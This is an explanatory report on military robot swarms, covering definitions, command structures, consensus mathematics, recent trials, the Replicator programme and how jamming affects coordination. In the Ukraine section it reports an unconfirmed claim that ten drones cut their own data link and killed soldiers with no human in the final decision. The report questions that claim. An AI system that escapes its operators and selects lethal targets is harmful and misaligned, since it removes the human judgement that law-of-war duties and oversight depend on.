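# Military robot swarms: what current theory can and cannot guarantee about coordination and human control

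## What is a military swarm, and what would it mean to guarantee its behaviour?

A military robot swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, boats, ground robots or submersibles) that coordinate with one another toward a common goal while a few people direct the group as a whole. Armed forces want swarms for searching large areas, patrolling perimeters, scouting ahead of troops and saturating air defences. By 2021 at least eleven states had announced research programmes, according to *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025). Swarms appeal largely because one person, who could not fly fifty aircraft, might direct a group of fifty that sorts out its own spacing, routes and division of labour. This autonomy is also a worry, because nobody orders most of what the group does in any detail. Mathematicians and engineers have proved a good deal about such groups, but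 it is a separate question whether their proofs give commanders and courts the human oversight they need.

### What counts as a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses a working definition of several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. This definition depends much more on coordination than on the number of robots. Some experts accept two robots as a swarm, while others want at least forty. The 1,218 drones that Intel flew at the 2018 Winter Olympics do not qualify, because an external computer commanded each drone and the drones made no decisions.

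A rough test of the definition is to remove one robot and see whether the others change what they do. In a salvo of individually piloted drones, such as Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web of June 2025, they don't; the pilots make any adjustments. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, calls an attack by many machines without internal coordination a "proto-swarm". In a centrally planned robot team, a computer outside the group plans every path, and the remaining robots keep to their old paths until it sends new ones. In a swarm, the missing robot's neighbours close the gap or take over its job themselves.

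Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, define a swarm more narrowly. They exclude any group with a designated leader, as well as a hundred drones run by a single operator, and by that definition they had seen no true swarm anywhere. Their definition should be treated with some caution, because Bates runs a company that sells the kind of distributed software the article recommends. The broader usage allows a leader, as long as the leader is itself a robot in the group (a *member*).

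People also have to get used to commanding a swarm as a group. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a set of 103 small drones released from an aircraft, somebody asked for each drone's flight plan. The drones had no individual flight plans because they worked out their paths in the air, so planners had to think instead about a box of airspace within which the whole group would stay.

### Four command structures

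Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, sorts the ways of organising a swarm into four, running from the most centralised to the least.

Under *central control*, members send what they sense to one planner, which gives each member its task. Because the planner has all this information, it finds a good plan quickly, and people can predict the result fairly well. However, central control needs high-bandwidth links, and losing the planner can cripple the swarm. Designers can reduce that weakness with a rule of succession. In Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's example, the surviving robot with the lowest tail number takes over. This works only if the successor carries the necessary equipment. If the swarm splits into two groups that cannot communicate, each group may promote its own leader.

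*Hierarchy* puts squad leaders between the top level and the other robots. Fewer messages have to reach any single point, and losing one squad leader does less damage. But orders have to pass down through the layers, and the delay grows with the size of the group. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the arrangement therefore suits small groups best.

With *consensus*, no member is in charge, and members exchange messages until they agree on an answer. For instance, they may hold an auction in which each one bids its travel cost for a job and the lowest bid wins. Consensus copes with low-bandwidth links and has no single point of failure, but it may need many rounds of messages. Verbruggen also points out that members of decentralised swarms decide using local information, without the overall view a central planner would have.

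In *emergent coordination*, members send each other no messages. They react to what they observe their neighbours doing, as fish do in a school, or to marks that others have left in the environment, as termites do when they build. Scharre describes such swarms as immune to direct jamming of communications, though smoke or dazzled cameras could still disrupt them. The drawback is that the swarm's specific actions may be impossible to predict.

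Scharre credits centralised swarms with reaching a workable plan sooner, while Verbruggen calls them slow to distribute commands. Both can be right, since making a plan and delivering it are different tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, who compare a slightly different set of architectures, find that none is best on all of resilience, predictability, speed, technical sophistication and the operator's influence. Scharre prefers a swarm that switches between structures, using bandwidth when it is available and otherwise relying on local decisions. That seems sensible, but it complicates any proof, because a theorem about one structure covers only the periods when the swarm uses it, and the switching needs a proof of its own.

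A *heterogeneous swarm*, whose members differ in sensors, speed, payload, radio or domain, is more complicated still. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for mixing machines, which is that when all members are identical, a fault or a change of weather that stops one is likely to stop them all. A mixed group can also divide roles, with a high-flying fixed-wing aircraft relaying messages for quadcopters that inspect buildings at close range.

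Mixed swarms have substantial drawbacks. Aircraft use radio and submersibles use sound, so some member has to translate between them, which adds delays. A member with a strong transmitter may reach others that cannot reply. Each type of vehicle needs its own low-level controller, and only another fast vehicle can properly replace a lost fast one. Joshi and colleagues observe that most existing work on planning and consensus assumes identical members. Their evidence for the benefits of mixed swarms is weak in places. In one simulation, a swarm in which at least 30 per cent of the aircraft were faster covered a map sooner than a swarm of uniform speed, which may show only that faster aircraft cover ground faster.

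### From local rules to group behaviour

Nearly all the theory starts from the *communication graph*, a diagram with a point for each member and a line between any two members that have a working link. In symbols it is $\mathcal{G}(t) = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{E}(t))$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of members and $\mathcal{E}(t)$ the set of links at time $t$. The links change over time because members move, hills block signals and opponents jam them. If a link works in only one direction, the line becomes an arrow. If the graph splits into pieces with no line between them, the split is called a *partition*.

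Each member follows a *local rule*, an instruction for acting on what it senses and hears from nearby members. The best-known set of local rules comes from Craig Reynolds, who used three to simulate bird flocks in 1987. Each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that are too close (separation), turns toward their average heading (alignment) and moves toward their average position (cohesion). It responds only to birds within a certain distance and angle of view, as *Flocking Behavior* (2025) explains.

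Take alignment alone. At each tick, member $i$ replaces its heading $\theta_i$ with the average of its own heading and those of the set $N_i$ of members it can hear:

$$\theta_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|+1}\Big(\theta_i(t) + \sum_{j \in N_i(t)} \theta_j(t)\Big)$$

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, start with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees. B receives the headings of both other drones, but A and C receive only B's. At each tick, every drone replaces its heading with the average of its own and those it receives. The headings are 15, 40 and 60 degrees after one tick and roughly 28, 38 and 50 after two, and they converge on about 38.6, a heading nobody chose. This is lower than the plain average of 40 because B has more links, so its initial heading counts for more.

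If the link between B and C is cut before the start, A and B settle on 15 degrees while C flies on at 90. If the links stay intact but a fault makes C ignore its neighbours, A and B gradually turn to 90 and follow it. A and B use the same rule every time, but the group ends up going somewhere quite different.

*Emergent behaviour* is group behaviour that arises from local rules without being written into any of them. It can be worked out by hand for three drones following one rule, but *A Call to Lagrangian Action* (2026) describes analytic solutions as intractable for the full set of flocking rules. Local rules can have surprising effects on the group. *EvoFlock* (2026) used simulated evolution to tune a flock, rewarded it for keeping an acceptable distance between neighbours, and found that alignment appeared without any reward for it. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm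 of UAVs* (2026) deliberately removed the alignment rule because its followers cannot tell which drone is the leader. Averaging over all neighbours would dilute the leader's turns, and the group might lose the leader altogether.

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten drones outdoors. Each drone followed a rule that aligned it with two influential neighbours and attracted it to them, with an adjustable strength for each effect. As the alignment strength increased, the group changed sharply from a loose cloud to an orderly school. The group was unsettled at settings of about 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation, but 0.1 to 0.2 with the real drones. Doubling the simulated group to twenty roughly doubled the alignment strength needed for the same order. A setting that keeps ten drones in formation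 may therefore leave twenty disordered under the same rule.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for deriving a swarm's behaviour from the rules its individual robots follow. Methods do exist for particular rules under particular conditions, and guarantees come from these.

### What a guarantee is

A *guarantee* is a proof that a property holds whenever a stated list of assumptions holds. One guarantee for the alignment rule above is that the differences between headings shrink toward zero under five assumptions: all links work in both directions, a chain of links joins any two members at every tick, all members update at the same moment, all members report honestly and follow the rule, and the initial headings lie within a half-circle, so that averaging them makes sense. Mathematicians can weaken several of these assumptions, but they cannot remove them all.

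The conclusion covers only headings, so two drones can satisfy it and still collide. The assumptions matter as much as the conclusion. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) aims to guarantee that a formation respects Reynolds' rules, but it assumes free space with no obstacles. That may be reasonable over open water, but the theorem does not apply in a city. An opponent can also make a guarantee inapplicable by jamming a communication link that the proof relies on.

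Properties also come in different kinds. *Safety* means that nothing bad ever happens, for example that no two members come within five metres of each other or that no member enters a forbidden area. *Progress* (computer scientists say "liveness") means that the job eventually gets done, for example that the swarm searches every part of an area. *Quality* concerns how well the swarm does the job, for example whether it finishes within 20 per cent of the shortest possible time. A swarm that never leaves the ground can be safe, so a safety proof alone does not show that the swarm is useful. Progress alone sets no limit on how long the job takes, so a commander usually wants progress by a deadline. That is a stronger property and needs stronger assumptions, typically a limit on how long messages can take.

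Guarantees also differ in strength. A *worst-case* guarantee covers every situation that the assumptions allow, including any that an enemy would deliberately choose. A *probabilistic* guarantee puts a number on the chance of failure, given a model of how things go wrong. For example, if each of three relays fails independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't apply if a jammer can silence all three at once, because the failures are then no longer independent.

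*Large-number* results treat the swarm almost as a fluid. They become accurate as the number of members grows, so they may be wrong for a swarm of thirty. They can predict what share of the members will be in a given area, but a commander can learn much less from them about any individual member. If one in a thousand strays from a swarm of ten thousand, there are ten stray vehicles, possibly armed.

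A *statistical* claim is only an estimate based on trials. If a hundred independent runs produce no collisions, we can estimate with 95 per cent confidence that collisions occur in fewer than about 3 per cent of runs under the same conditions. The estimate may not hold under different conditions, as the gap between simulation and flight in the work of Verdoucq and colleagues shows. Such evidence is still valuable and often the only kind available.

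An average can also hide the worst case. Joshi and colleagues define a resilience index by dividing performance under each type of failure by normal performance and averaging the results. If nine types of failure do no harm and the tenth ends the mission, the index is 0.9. But an enemy who knows about the tenth type will choose it, and performance will then be zero.

### Two meanings of control

"Control" means one thing to an engineer and another to a lawyer, and arguments about swarms often slide between the two.

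In engineering, a system has a state $x$ (positions, speeds, battery levels), inputs $u$ and disturbances $w$ such as wind. Controlling the system means choosing inputs that bring the state to where it should be and keep it there despite the disturbances. This definition does not require a person. A thermostat controls a room's temperature, and a swarm that holds its formation in a gale is well controlled even if nobody is supervising it.

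A lawyer asks who judged that force should be used, what they understood when they did so, and who answers for the result. The contested standard of *meaningful human control*, which requires people to keep enough understanding of and influence over each use of force, belongs to this second sense. A system can have one kind of control without the other. A swarm may hold a perfect ring around the wrong building. Or an operator may approve every strike within two seconds of the machine's recommendation, making the decision with hardly any judgement. Verbruggen warns about operators who formally decide but have lost track of the situation or never seriously examined the machine's recommendations.

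In the military phrase "command and control", command means deciding what is to be done and control means seeing that it gets done. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that a swarm, once launched, takes over some of the detailed local control that officers used to exercise. Some swarm researchers prefer to speak only of commanding a swarm, because they hope to avoid steering each member.

A *human in the loop* must approve each action before it happens, while a *human on the loop* watches the machines act and can intervene. Being on the loop lets one person oversee more vehicles, but it is of little use if the communication link is down or the action is over before anyone understands what is happening. Verbruggen notes that supervisors get bored and lose attention, and that someone who takes over in an emergency first needs time to work out what state the system is in.

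This oversight is meant to uphold duties set by the law of war. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precaution* requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules. Hälterlein reports widespread scepticism that anyone can build and deploy military swarms in compliance with such principles. The duty to cancel is especially difficult to meet with a swarm, because a commander who learns that the target is a school must stop members that may no longer be able to receive the order.

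## How close are today's military systems to the swarms that theory describes?

In Ukraine and in several Western test programmes, small groups of aircraft, usually fewer than a dozen, now coordinate partly on their own while one person or a small crew directs them. Nobody has publicly shown a large mixed swarm that can keep dividing up its work while an enemy jams it.

Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that built or bought the machines, and they seldom publish their failures. The last column of the table is therefore as important as the number of vehicles.

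| Date | Vehicles | What the machines coordinated | What a person decided | Radio conditions | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Perdix: 103 small drones released from US fighters | Formation, and closing gaps in it | The group's mission | No word of jamming | Pentagon |
| June 2017 | 119 small fixed-wing drones, China | Reportedly formation flying | Unknown | No word of jamming | The maker and Chinese state media |
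| 2018 | CODE: up to 6 real and 24 simulated aircraft, US | Search, and sharing out targets | Mission objectives | Scenarios without communications or GPS | DARPA, which ran the trial |
| Around mid-2024 | 10 armed drones, Ukraine | Unclear | Reportedly only to switch on the autonomous mode | Drones reportedly cut their own link | One industry figure; unconfirmed |
| June 2025 | Spider's Web: about 100 attack drones, Ukraine | Nothing known | Reportedly one pilot flew each drone | Pilots needed live links | Ukrainian officials |
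| By 2025 | Drones with Swarmer software, usually 3, Ukraine | Which bomber attacks, and when | Target zone, strikes, aborting | Operator can transmit once a minute | Press report quoting an officer who used it |
| 2026 | 8 uncrewed aircraft, British Army | Group tasks; method unpublished | The group's orders | No word of jamming | British defence ministry |
| September 2026 | Lockheed Martin defensive drones, number unknown | Shape of a barrier against another swarm | Unknown | Some drones briefly lost their link | Lockheed Martin |
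| 26 October 2026 | Several US collaborative combat aircraft | Formation and air combat tactics | Unknown | Unknown | Shield AI, the software's maker |
| 12 November 2026 | 18 drones launched by a US Army ground robot | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | US Army |

### Trials outside combat

The Perdix drones held a formation and closed up when some of them dropped out, which is close to what the flocking rules predict. This behavior does not involve the harder problem of deciding which drone does what under attack.

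CODE, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, was more ambitious. A human mission leader set objectives, and the aircraft searched for targets and divided them among themselves, including targets that appeared without warning. When they lost contact with the leader, they kept pursuing their existing objectives. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, this was closer to the theory than much of what has followed. But four-fifths of the full-size group was simulated, and simulations include only the radio problems their programmers thought of. DARPA later flew larger groups in its OFFSET programme, which also studied the workload of the people in charge.

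The British Army's group is smaller but closer to ordinary service. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, tested two competing systems, one from BlueBear, a Saab company, and one from a consortium led by Applied Intuition. Soldiers have since spent eight weeks experimenting with a test bed of eight aircraft, and the Army plans more trials through 2027. Dstl does not give failure rates, mention jamming or explain how the aircraft divide their work.

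Other recent trials are on a similar scale. In June 2026, British, American and Australian troops launched up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain to scan assigned areas, according to the Romanian outlet Mediafax. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters flying over forests and sending footage to operators. The French company Thales is flying a system that would let one operator control a group of drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

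Lockheed Martin's trial bears more directly on the theory because some of its drones temporarily lost their connection. At the T-REX exercise in September 2026, the defending drones formed a three-dimensional barrier in front of an opposing swarm and reshaped it as the attackers changed course. According to Mediafax, the company claims that the barrier kept working despite the lost connections. This claim would be much more informative if Lockheed Martin said how many drones it cut off at once, and for how long. A drone that misses two seconds of messages can probably carry on from its neighbours' last known positions, but if jamming splits the group in half for ten minutes, each half may try to build the whole barrier by itself.

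Collaborative combat aircraft, which the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters, are far larger and more expensive. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that several flew together and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not disclose how many took part or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Practising tactics against another aircraft suggests more coordination than holding formation does. But aircraft can fly in formation by following a leader, so outsiders can learn little from the flight about how the group would cope without one.

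The Army's demonstration at Grafenwöhr in Germany is even harder to interpret. A ground robot drove out of a shipping container and launched 18 drones, which attacked a target on the range. The Army called the attack coordinated and autonomous. GSMinfo's *Армія США показала робота, який виїжджає з контейнера й запускає рій* points out that the Army did not explain whether the drones exchanged information or only carried out tasks prepared in advance. A successful strike looks much the same either way, so to tell the difference, observers would have had to remove a drone in flight and see whether the others took over its task.

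The demonstration's main aim may have been scale rather than coordination. Dir.bg's *Армията на САЩ показа как може да изстрелва рояци от дронове* quotes Troy Brannon, the Army adviser who led it, as saying that the point was to have large numbers of cheap, lethal systems.

### Combat reports from Ukraine

Each drone in Spider's Web had its own pilot, so the operation was not a swarm. The best evidence that small swarms have become routine in Ukraine is the use of Swarmer's software. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical group of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets the zone to search, orders strikes on targets seen in the reconnaissance video and can abort the mission. The drones calculate when each bomber should act, based on its distance to the target, remaining battery and munitions. They also adjust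 to one another's movements and avoid collisions. The operator can transmit only once a minute, so the drones have to operate without new instructions in between. One officer's unit had used the software more than 100 times.

This is about the easiest form of *task allocation* (deciding which member does which job). Two bombers can attack in only two orders, and a computer can compare both. Twenty-five bombers have about $10^{25}$ possible orders, so a program can't check them all and has to use a shortcut, which then needs a proof of how good its results are. Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones but had tested it with at most 25, and was preparing a test with 100.

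The usual crew is also three people: an operator, a planner and a navigator. With three drones, that is one person per drone, the same ratio as in Spider's Web. If the same crew could handle 25 drones, far fewer people would be needed per drone, but the published account does not establish that three people can do this in combat.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim about human control rather than coordination. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says ten drones cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human part in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and officially it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without people. A drone with no data link may also leave no operator log or video, so there may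 be no evidence to settle whether this happened.

Even if the story is true, the ten drones may not have formed a swarm. Each could have killed without human approval and without coordinating with the others. Swarmer's drones do coordinate, but a person orders the strikes. Coordination and target selection are separate capabilities, and a machine can have either one alone, but people arguing about autonomous weapons often conflate them.

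### Chinese claims

Chinese organisations have announced larger numbers of drones, but with weaker evidence. In 2017 state media reported that China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, had flown 119 small fixed-wing drones in formation. The report is fair evidence that the company could launch and fly many aircraft at once. It does little to show that the drones coordinated with each other, because drones can also fly in formation by following preloaded routes.

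Chinese academic work is better documented. In 2022 engineers at Zhejiang University described in *Science Robotics* how ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest. The drones used onboard cameras and computers and shared their planned paths by radio. Other researchers can examine the method, so the paper is much stronger evidence than a parade or a broadcast. But no enemy interfered with the flight, and the paper does not show what the Chinese armed forces have in service.

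Bates and Quick suggest that a competitor of the United States is developing a true distributed swarm, and they single out Chinese swarm research. They name no system or test, so readers cannot check how far the development has progressed.

### Whether these systems count as swarms

Accounts disagree about whether military swarms exist yet, mostly because they define swarms differently. Drawing on interviews with at least a hundred specialists, Bates and Quick concluded in August 2025 that true swarming did not yet exist. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls autonomously coordinating swarms a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine.

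Bates and Quick explain their standard with an imagined battle between two groups of 500 drones. Blue has a single operator who directs prearranged formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself. Red's drones agree on a shared picture of the battle and assign one drone to each target. They keep that picture up to date over short-range links even when jamming cuts them off from their human operators. Only Red meets their standard for a swarm. Blue's drones may well waste effort because several can choose the same target, and if Blue loses its operator, nobody can change the plan.

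Swarmer's three drones fall between the two. They decide among themselves when to attack, as Red would, but one operator orders the strikes. It is also unclear from public accounts whether one of the three acts as leader.

The British Army applies a different test, based on what the commander does. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon, who plans its future capabilities, describes true swarms in Dstl's announcement as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups". If a computer on the ground calculated every aircraft's path, the group might look the same to the commander as one whose aircraft coordinated among themselves.

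The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) defines swarming broadly, as uncrewed systems autonomously coordinating with one another to accomplish a mission, but still treats it as mostly a future capability. It says that deploying swarms would probably require further advances in artificial intelligence, networked communications or both. Taken literally, the definition seems to cover Swarmer's three drones. The report's caution makes more sense for the large, varied fleets that the United States wants to buy.

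Whether the theory applies to a system depends less on whether the system counts as a swarm than on which machine makes each decision and what the others do when they lose contact with it. For example, a theorem about agreement among members doesn't apply if a ground station plans every path. The 2026 trials could have made Bates and Quick out of date, but the organisations that ran them have not published enough detail to tell.

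### What went wrong with Replicator

Replicator was the main US attempt to field cheap autonomous vehicles in large numbers. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched it in August 2023 to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. It aimed to field thousands of vehicles within two years, with a budget of about $1 billion over that period. The vehicles were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk losing.

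The Pentagon's Replicator programme began as a way to buy systems, with swarming as a possible later use. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) recounts that Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023. Software to let a mixed fleet collaborate in a contested battlespace became a priority only in the second batch, which she approved the following summer. By the time the Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command, it had already begun to receive vehicles that this software would have to coordinate.

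In field exercises, the software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets of vehicles, according to Newsmax, citing The Wall Street Journal. In Project Kahuna, a 2024 Pacific exercise, drones from different manufacturers at times struggled to coordinate through software from the defence company Anduril. A Pentagon analysis also found that many Replicator systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications, which is likely in a Pacific war. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* reports that the Pentagon had trouble even buying software that could command large numbers of different drones.

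Some problems were more ordinary, such as a malfunctioning rudder and designs that existed only on paper when the Pentagon selected them. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled during a US naval test off California in July 2025. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat from a rival manufacturer struck it and vaulted over its deck. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software. It is unclear from public accounts whether the boats' coordination failed or the moving boat did not detect the other. Either way, a proof of collision avoidance that assumes every boat can manoeuvre would not have covered the stalled one.

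Hicks and Sherman defend the programme, but they are hardly neutral, since she launched it and he worked on her speeches about it. They say it was on schedule when they left office in January 2025. They cite a former official who said that the military had received hundreds of systems by June 2025 and had thousands more under contract, but acknowledge not knowing whether the programme met its August deadline. The Congressional Research Service reports that only hundreds were in the field by that deadline. These accounts are compatible, but both count vehicles, and a programme could deliver all its vehicles on time without those vehicles being able to work as a swarm.

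### Replicator's successors

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Newsmax reports that the group had less than two years to deliver. Two former officials told The Washington Times (2025) that the new arrangement risked running into problems the Defense Innovation Unit had already worked through.

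In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put nearly all drone and counter-drone programmes, including the work of both organisations, under one manager. In September he announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and due to be operational by 1 October 2027. An interim effort called Project Agincourt is preparing for it, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). By mid-October the Pentagon was merging the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group into a new task force, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. Responsibility for the coordination problem had shifted three times in little more than a year.

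The Pentagon plans to spend $54 billion on autonomous warfare, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). In October, however, Congress had not yet approved the defence budget for fiscal 2027, and the new command also needs congressional approval.

Deliveries have picked up. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 the department supplied US forces in the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and submersibles. It also supplied more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. The Pentagon seems to be getting better at buying in quantity, but these figures don't measure whether the machines can work together.

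### The orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon's most direct public attempt to solve the coordination problem is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy launched it in January 2026, with up to $100 million in awards. They want software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for vehicles from many manufacturers, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).

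Companies could enter only before the first of several increasingly difficult rounds, or "sprints", and any company that fails a round is out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to state in plain language the effects they want, with limits, timing and priorities. He also said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. This requirement is demanding and much harder to test than whether a boat reaches its waypoint.

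The competition has probably taken longer than planned. The certification vendor AI CERTs, a weak source, reported that it would last roughly six months and that the software had to work while disconnected. The results were still unpublished in November 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators test each entry live to see whether it reduces the operator's workload and can integrate different vehicles, and that the department will release results when the competition ends. Until then, outsiders can't tell how well any entry performs or whether the testers jammed it.

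Even a winning orchestrator might not create a swarm, because it could assign each vehicle's task from the operator's console, which is central control. If it instead gives the group a goal and lets the vehicles divide the work, they need their own coordination method that still works when they can reach only some of their neighbours.

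## Can a swarm stay coordinated when its radio links are jammed or lost?

A swarm can stay coordinated over patchy radio links as long as messages still get around the whole group often enough. If two parts of the swarm lose all contact for a long time, no algorithm can let both act freely and keep them in agreement. Between these extremes, jamming mostly delays agreement, so the robots still reach it, but perhaps too late for it to be useful.

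### How neighbours reach agreement

The basic tool is consensus, applied here to a value such as a heading, a meeting time or the estimated position of a lost boat. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the standard linear version. Each member $i$ holds a number $x_i$, and at every tick $k$ it moves that number some way toward its neighbours' numbers:

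$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} \big(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\big)$$

$N_i$ is the set of members that $i$ can hear, and the step size $\varepsilon$ sets how far it moves.

The three drones from the earlier example start with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, with B in the middle, and the step size is one third. A is 30 degrees below B, so it moves up by 10. B moves down by 10 because of A and up by 20 because of C, ending at 40. C moves down by 20 to 70. After another tick the headings are 20, 40 and 60, and they continue to approach 40, the plain average. The alignment rule ended at 38.6 because B counted for more. Under this rule, each link changes its two drones' headings by equal and opposite amounts, so the total stays the same. The rule is useful when the numbers are measurements from equally good sensors, because their plain average is usually the best estimate.

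Members are certain to agree under two conditions. Messages must be able to travel, directly or through other members, from every member to every other, and the step size $\varepsilon$ must be positive but smaller than $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours any member has. If the step is too large, members overshoot. For example, two drones with a step size of 1 swap values forever. The proof also assumes that every member follows the rule honestly.

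One-way links in mixed swarms can change the value the swarm agrees on. If small drones receive signals from a relay aircraft that can't receive theirs, they will still agree, but on the relay's starting value, and their own measurements will have no effect.

### Why long chains are slow

The speed of consensus depends on the graph's *algebraic connectivity*, $\lambda_2$, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix. This matrix is a square table with a row and a column for each member. Each diagonal entry is a member's number of neighbours, and every other entry is −1 if the two members have a link and 0 if they don't. Each eigenvalue gives the rate at which one pattern of disagreement dies out. The smallest is always zero, because nothing changes once everyone agrees. The pattern that dies out most slowly does so at rate $\lambda_2$, which is also zero if the graph is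 in pieces. If the graph is connected and the step $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each tick multiplies the remaining disagreement by at most $1 - \varepsilon\lambda_2$.

For a chain in which every link works and each member hears only the one ahead and the one behind, $\lambda_2 = 2 - 2\cos(\pi/n)$, where $n$ is the number of members. This is about 0.098 for 10 members and 0.00099 for 100, so the longer chain reaches agreement roughly a hundred times more slowly. With a step size of one third, cutting the slowest-fading disagreement to 1 per cent takes about 140 ticks in the short chain and 14,000 in the long one. At ten ticks a second, that is 14 seconds and 23 minutes respectively.

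A swarm can reach agreement much faster if a few of its links connect distant members. In a simulation of 100 members with 300 links, Olfati-Saber and colleagues found that randomly rewiring some links gave agreement about 22 times faster than linking each member only to its nearest neighbours. Matching that speed with only nearest-neighbour links took 1,000 links. In a real swarm, long-distance links need stronger transmitters and are probably among the first to fail under jamming.

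Adding links can also make coordination worse when messages arrive late. In the continuous-time version of the rule, with the same delay on every two-way link, members agree only if the delay is shorter than $\pi/(2\lambda_n)$, where $\lambda_n$ is the largest eigenvalue. If each member corrects at a rate of one per second for each neighbour, a long chain tolerates a delay of about 0.39 seconds, while a group of 50 that all communicate through one hub tolerates about 0.03 seconds. With longer delays, members keep correcting for differences that no longer exist, and their values swing ever more widely. Olfati-Saber and colleagues also analyse a formation that became unstable when one vehicle began using its position relative to one extra neighbour.

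### Links that come and go

So far we have assumed a fixed graph, which is unrealistic for moving vehicles even without an enemy. Suppose A and B can talk only on even ticks, and B and C only on odd ones. The three are never all connected at once, but over any two successive ticks B can relay a message between A and C.

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved that the alignment rule still works in such cases if the links meet one condition. It must be possible to divide time into back-to-back intervals, none longer than some fixed limit, so that the links that worked at any point during each interval together connect all the robots, directly or through other robots. All headings then converge to a common one. The links may otherwise appear and vanish in any pattern, including one that an enemy picks. The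 proof assumes two-way links and ignores noise.

A commander can't use this result to predict which heading the swarm will settle on, because that depends on the order in which links come and go. The final heading always lies between the most extreme initial headings. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that, with different weights in the averaging, the swarm settles on the plain average of the initial headings. They also give a minimum convergence speed, but only for swarms whose graph is connected at every moment. Such a swarm converges at least as fast as its worst graph would allow.

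A jammer that permanently silences one member breaks the assumption. If jamming is intermittent and messages get through once every ten minutes, the assumption can still hold, with a limit somewhat above ten minutes, and in theory the headings eventually agree. But the drones keep flying in the meantime. When the link between B and C failed in the original alignment example, A and B settled on 15 degrees while C kept flying at 90. At 20 metres per second, C would be almost 15 kilometres from the others after ten minutes, and may well be out of range when the jamming stops.

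The theorem doesn't rule this out, because Jadbabaie and colleagues treat the pattern of links as given and deliberately leave out how it depends on the members' positions. A designer therefore has to add a rule for what a member does when it loses contact, such as circling or returning to a meeting point, and then show that the rule restores the links.

### How much the radio can carry

Large swarms can run short of radio capacity even without jamming. Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The capacity of wireless networks*, studied $n$ radios at random positions, each sending to a randomly chosen other. Messages travel in short hops, and each hop uses airtime that nearby radios need, so each radio's data rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Growing from 10 members to 1,000 therefore cuts each member's rate to about a seventeenth. Even with ideal placement and routing, the rate falls as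 $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Linear consensus mostly avoids this limit because members communicate only with their neighbours, so pairs that are far enough apart can use the same frequency at the same time. The limit matters when every member needs data from every other, as in the shared picture of the battle that Bates and Quick imagine for 500 drones. Their Red swarm would have to summarise the data heavily or have each member keep a detailed picture only of its own surroundings.

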